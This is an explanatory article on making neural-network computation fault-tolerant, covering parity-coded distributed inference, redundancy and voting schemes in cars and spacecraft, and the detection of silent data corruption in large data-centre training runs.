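Suppose a layer has inputs 10 and 5. Worker A holds the weights (2, 1), worker B holds (3, 4), and the parity worker holds their sum, (5, 5):

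| Worker | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10 + 1 × 5 | 25 |
| B | 3 × 10 + 4 × 5 | 50 |
| Parity | 5 × 10 + 5 × 5 | 75 |

If B's result is missing, the device that collects the results calculates 75 − 25 = 50. If A's is missing, it calculates 75 − 50 = 25. Because the layer is linear, adding the weights adds the outputs, so the recovery is exact apart from rounding. The designer can calculate the parity weights in advance.

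Hadidi, Cao and Kim (2021), in *Creating Robust Deep Neural Networks With Coded Distributed Computing for IoT Systems*, tested shared redundancy on groups of up to 12 Raspberry Pi computers connected by WiFi. One parity worker can cover any number of workers, N, that share a layer, so the system needs 1 + 1/N times the original hardware instead of twice as much. For four workers, that means 25 per cent more hardware instead of 100. The saving depends on all the workers receiving the same inputs and holding different weights. If they split the inputs instead, the parity worker has to do the whole layer's work.

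In one test, five computers ran the image classifier AlexNet, and two of them shared its largest layer. When one of these two failed, the system took tens of seconds to detect the failure. The other then took over its work, and each inference took 2.4 times as long on average. With a sixth computer as a parity worker, the same failure caused no interruption or slowdown.

The parity worker also helps when a result is merely late. A fully connected layer took 50 milliseconds to compute on one computer, but at least a third of the results in a four-computer group took more than 100 milliseconds to arrive. Using the parity result instead of waiting for the slowest worker improved performance by up to 35 per cent.

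Other layers still need their own protection. Hadidi and colleagues calculated that, in a group of computers running a video network, two spares would protect 67 or 73 per cent of the group with parity and duplication combined, and 44 or 36 per cent with duplication alone, depending on how the group divides the work.

Coding makes late answers rarer without setting a firm upper limit on the delay. Suppose each worker misses the deadline 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others:

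| Arrangement | Devices | Missed deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers | 2 | 9.8% |
| Two workers and a parity worker | 3 | 0.7% |
| Two workers, each duplicated | 4 | 0.5% |

Parity gives most of the benefit of duplication with one fewer device. But interference on a shared WiFi channel can delay every worker at once, so none of these arrangements can guarantee meeting a hard deadline.

### Nonlinear layers and wrong results

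Subtraction can't recover a missing result once the workers have applied an activation function such as ReLU. Suppose A's sum is 6 and B's is −4, so the parity worker's sum is 2. ReLU turns these into 6, 0 and 2. If A's result is missing, subtraction gives 2 − 0 = 2 instead of 6. The workers must therefore send their sums before applying ReLU, and the collecting device applies it after recovering any missing sum. In a network with many coded layers, the devices must then exchange data at each one, which is slow over WiFi.

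Lagrange coding extends exact recovery to polynomials, which do not include ReLU. *Berrut Approximated Coded Computing* (2020) shows how quickly the number of results needed grows with the polynomial's degree. To process K inputs with a polynomial of degree d, the collecting device needs (K − 1) × d + 1 results. With four inputs, it needs 4 results for a linear function and 7 for a quadratic one. Ten layers that each squared their values would form a polynomial of degree 1,024 and need 3,073 results.

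For whole networks, researchers therefore accept approximate recovery. *Parity Models* (2019) combines several inputs into one and trains a separate network on the combination, whose output helps reconstruct a missing prediction. Moradi, Tahmasebi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundation for General Coded Computing*, choose the combinations to minimise the average squared error of the recovered outputs. In tests on networks with millions of parameters, their method was more accurate than earlier ones. The collecting device fits a curve through the results that arrive and reads the missing values from it (*Manifold-Aware General Coded Computing for Straggler-Resilient Distributed Computing*, 2026). A small error in the recovered scores often leaves the predicted label unchanged, but it rules out voting that requires outputs to match bit for bit.

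Wrong results are harder to handle than missing ones, because a missing result shows which worker failed. Suppose A reports 25, B reports 54, and the parity worker, which should report their sum, reports 75. The sum is off, but any of the three could be wrong. *Robust Berrut-Approximated Coded Computing via Discrete Cosine Transforms* (2026) therefore treats workers that return nothing separately from workers that return corrupted results. In Lagrange coding, tolerating one wrong worker takes as many extra workers as tolerating two late ones, according to *List-Decodable Coded Computing* (2021).

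A single parity worker can therefore replace one missing result or detect one wrong result, but not both at once. If the device uses the parity result to fill a gap, it can no longer check the results that did arrive.

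## What do cars, satellites and data centres do in practice?

Most of the results so far come from simulations and laboratory tests. Companies and space agencies use a narrower range of methods in the systems they have deployed. None of the deployed systems described here runs three identical copies of a large neural network.

### Two driving computers

Tesla's AI4 computer contains two processors that run the same tasks and continually check each other's results, according to TeslaMagz's *Tesla AI4 brings two parallel brains to self-driving and Optimus*. If one has an error, the other takes control. Tesla's first computer of this type entered volume production in March 2019, according to WikiChip. In that design, a small lockstep processor checked whether the two main chips' driving plans matched before the car acted on them.

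As in any DMR system, one processor can take over smoothly only if the other crashes or detects its own fault. After any other mismatch, the car needs a different response. For now, it has a driver who can intervene, and Tesla writes in *AI Computer Installations* that its cars require active supervision.

The second processor does not protect against model errors if both processors run the same networks on the same camera images. For nearly two decades, developers agreed that a driverless car needs several types of sensor, but Tesla broke with this view in 2016 (Asterisk's *Seeing Like a Sedan*).

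BMW's Personal Pilot L3 uses different sensors and lets the driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues describe its design in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (2025). A "comfort channel" combines all the sensors and normally drives the car. The system also calculates safety limits, such as a minimum distance to the car ahead, from individual sensor channels. It votes on whether the car is in danger, not on how to steer, and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of these limits.

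In a simplified example, Werling and colleagues use a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. If they miss a pedestrian with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, independently of one another, the vote misses with probability

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

Suppose the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians in 1,000 encounters. Their estimated probabilities of a miss are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, which gives about 11 missed pedestrians per million encounters for the complete car. Showing this by testing only the complete car would take about 100,000 encounters without a miss, 100 times as many as the sensor tests used.

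The saving depends on the channels failing independently. In another example, the system must not fail to react to a partly blocked lane more than once in 2 million cases. Three equally good channels could each fail about once in 2,450 cases and still meet that limit if their failures were independent. But if heavy spray blinded two sensors at once in one case per million, that alone would be twice the limit. In the simulation, higher speed shortened the detection distance of all three sensors. The remedy was to limit the car's speed relative to traffic in the next lane, because adding another sensor would not have solved the problem.

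### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Mobileye, which makes driving chips and software, also relies on different sensors. In 2020, it was developing two completely separate self-driving systems (Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy*). Its chief executive and chief technology officer described a more general scheme in slides (Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*).

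Mobileye proposes a two-out-of-three vote among camera, radar and lidar for yes-or-no decisions such as emergency braking. Braking on a signal from any one sensor would triple the rate of unnecessary braking, according to the Driving Vision News report *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"*.

A majority vote does not work for the position of a lane, because three systems may give three slightly different positions. Mobileye's scheme instead gives the systems different jobs. The Primary predicts where the lane is, the Guardian checks whether that prediction is valid, and the Fallback makes its own prediction, which the car uses if the Guardian rejects the first. If each system is wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the car uses a wrong lane in three cases:

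- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it: ε²
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it, and the Fallback is also wrong: ε²(1 − ε)
- The Primary is right, the Guardian wrongly rejects it, and the Fallback is wrong: ε²(1 − ε)

The total is 3ε² − 2ε³, exactly the failure probability of three copies with a majority vote.

Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also argue against training a single network on all the sensors. In their mathematical model, the radar and lidar signals are easy to learn from and the camera signal is hard. Separately trained networks combined by majority vote reach an error of order ε². A single network stays at an error of ε for about 1/ε times as long as it would take to learn the camera task alone. The model is artificial, so it shows that this problem can occur but doesn't measure how serious it is in real traffic.

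BMW's fallback design closely resembles this scheme, according to Werling and colleagues. Mobileye is still planning its own robotaxi service, which would use independent sensing systems in parallel (TechTime's *Mobileye to Launch Robotaxi Service, Taking on Waymo and Tesla*).

### A backup that only has to stop the car

A third full copy of the driving software would need as much computing power as the first, and electrical power is limited. Tesla's 2019 computer was limited to 100 watts, according to Cutress's notes in *Hot Chips 31 Live Blogs* (2019).

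*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* (2019) compares triplication with two alternatives. In the first, a safety path with reduced perception and planning runs alongside the normal one. In the second, the main path detects its own hardware failures and signals a switch to hand control to a standby fallback path.

The backup can be simpler because it does not have to follow a route, overtake or give a comfortable ride. A car travelling at 60 km/h that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 4 seconds and 35 metres. A backup computer that fails once in 10,000 hours on average has about a one in 9 million chance of failing during those 4 seconds. The backup must be working when the emergency begins, so the car has to keep testing it.

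A simple backup may also drive too cautiously. In simulations, the fallback layer of *SafetyNet* (2021) reduced collisions by 95 per cent but increased passive behaviour by 29.5 per cent. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes combining a voter for several different AI perception models with a separate path that uses no AI.

### What the safety standards allow

The car standard ISO 26262 covers faults in hardware and software. Model errors fall under a separate standard, ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as built but perceive or decide badly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) still uses the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 as its baseline.

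ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D, with D the strictest. A maker can split a strict requirement between redundant parts. For example, two parts developed to ASIL B can together meet an ASIL D requirement, under two conditions:

- The parts must be sufficiently independent. Two copies of one program are not independent with respect to software faults.
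- Each part must meet the original requirement by itself.

Werling and colleagues conclude that perception systems fail the second condition. No camera system detects every pedestrian in all conditions, so no single channel can meet a requirement to do so. In their example, each of the three channels therefore keeps the original level, ASIL B, although the vote makes the whole system much safer. They suggest a revised standard could let makers justify a split with a numerical analysis. Until then, redundancy can reduce the risk but not the development work on each channel.

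ISO/PAS 8800 adapts these standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers AI models, while ISO 26262 still covers ordinary components, even inside an AI system (*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, 2025). A conventional voter would therefore fall under ISO 26262 and the networks it compares under ISO/PAS 8800. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that the maker has already worked out how reliable each AI component must be. Werling and colleagues object that working this out is the difficult step for a Level 3 car. With redundant channels, the required reliability of each depends on how often they fail together.

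ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which covers all industries, includes redundancy, ensembles and diversity among its architectural measures. It also covers supervision that keeps an AI system within safe limits, and ways to detect when to switch to another system. As a technical report, it provides guidance rather than requirements. ISO/IEC is preparing TS 22440, a series of technical specifications with the same title. The comment period on a draft of part 3, which contains examples, closed in April 2026.

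### Ordinary chips in orbit

Radiation-hardened processors resist bit flips but are usually much slower than commercial ones. The US research satellite ARGOS, launched in 1999, carried a computer board of each type. In *Strategies for Fault-Tolerant, Space-Based Computing* (2002), Lovellette and colleagues report that the commercial board had about ten times the throughput of the hardened one and used less power. The extra throughput more than made up for the time its protective software took.

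The commercial board had no ECC circuits, so bit flips corrupted its operating system and programs, and it needed frequent resets. *Software-Implemented EDAC Protection Against SEUs* (Shirvani, Saxena and McCluskey, 2000) describes a program that regularly read through the stored code, checked it against an ECC and repaired flipped bits. This appreciably increased the board's uptime. To detect processor errors, test programs executed instructions twice and compared the results.

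Software ECC suited program code because the code rarely changed. Protecting all the data this way might have been impractical, since the software would have had to update the check bits after every change. The weights of a trained network also rarely change, so this method suits them better than it suits activations.

ARGOS combined restarts, memory repair and repeated execution. SpaceX's Dragon capsule also used commercial processors, and it used voting. It had three flight computers, each with two processors that checked each other. John Muratore of SpaceX told *Aviation Week* in 2012 that two computers always had to agree on critical actions near the International Space Station. The third computer let the capsule continue after a failure.

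In October 2012, while a Dragon capsule was attached to the International Space Station, one of its three flight computers failed after a suspected radiation strike. It restarted but did not rejoin the other two, which completed the mission. Several other units, including a GPS receiver, recovered after the crew or ground controllers switched them off and on again.

A single chip can be enough for less critical work. The European Space Agency's small satellite Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, ran a neural network on Intel's commercial Myriad 2 chip to discard cloudy pictures, where a wrong answer loses one picture. Safe-NEureka, the accelerator that can switch between fast and redundant operation, is designed to combine critical and less critical work, but it has not flown.

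### Silent data corruption in data centres

In data centres, defective chips are a bigger source of silent data corruption than particle strikes. Meta (2025) reports about one silent data corruption fault per 1,000 devices, compared with about one soft-error bit flip per million. The defects may cause errors only with certain data, temperatures or voltages.

The latest detailed figures come from ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 35 million GPU-hours of monitored language model training, where a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour. Thirteen faulty processors caused 18 incidents of silent data corruption, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a single processor would have an incident about every 220 years, and a job on 10,000 processors about every eight days.

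Other operators report similar frequencies. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one silent data corruption event every one to two weeks in Google's clusters. It also cites a Meta training run on 16,000 processors that failed every 2.78 hours, with 1.4 per cent of failures due to silent data corruption, or about one every eight days. Meta's figure covers only corruption that interrupted the run, whereas 15 of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused no visible failure, so the true rates may differ more than these figures suggest.

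### Why operators remove machines instead of triplicating work

All the incidents that Lei and colleagues detected came from lasting hardware faults and recurred on the same processors, so removing those processors prevents further errors. The team removed faulty processors during the monitoring period and found 13 incidents in the first half and five in the second.

One system checks for errors during training by using checksums and comparing calculations that training already performs twice. It repeats suspicious calculations when processors would otherwise be idle. The system slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Running three copies of a job that uses 10,000 processors would require another 20,000 processors. Even if each incident lost ten hours of work, one incident every eight days would waste only about 5 per cent of the training time.

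Faulty processors are harder to find than to remove. On one processor known to be faulty, only one of 50 identical training runs went wrong. Standard diagnostic tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective processors that Zheng and colleagues studied. Testing before deployment isn't enough either, because only a quarter of the faults had appeared by then, and 40 per cent appeared after about a year of use. Meta tests its whole server fleet every 45 to 60 days and runs shorter tests alongside normal work.

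ByteDance uses DMR briefly when it suspects a fault. Its diagnostic system splits the job's processors into two groups, gives them the same data and compares their results bit by bit. This adds 3 per cent to the running time during the test. The job can resume within an hour without the suspect group, and engineers then look for the faulty processor offline. Bit-exact comparison requires a fixed order of arithmetic, which changed the duration of a training step by less than 0.01 per cent.

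Corruption during inference is more urgent because users may receive wrong answers immediately. Meta warns that one fault can affect thousands of users. To limit the overhead of checking, the company can compare neurons' outputs with their usual ranges on only a sample of requests.

### Why the choices differ

| | Car | Satellite | Data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence of a wrong result | Possible injury within seconds | From one lost picture to a lost spacecraft | Wasted training or wrong answers |
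| Power available | About 100 watts for Tesla's 2019 computer | Often only a few watts on a small satellite | Megawatts, but each extra copy displaces other work |
| Repair | In a workshop, after the car has stopped | Usually only restarts and reloading | Staff can replace the machine |
| Time to respond | Often less than a second | From seconds near another spacecraft to hours for pictures | Minutes to hours for training |
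| Typical protection | Second computer or simpler fallback | Restarts and memory repair, with voting for critical actions | Testing, checksums and removal |

Cars and data centres handle faults differently largely because they have different amounts of time to respond. A data centre can restart a training job from a state saved hours earlier, but a car cannot undo a collision, so its backup must be ready before the fault occurs. A car can usually reach safety by stopping, so the designer can replace a third copy with something simpler.

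A satellite has no spare machines or technician on board, but it often has time. If it can restart and process a picture again later, running three copies all the time would waste scarce power. During an approach to a space station, a restart could take too long, so Dragon's third computer was worth the extra weight and power.
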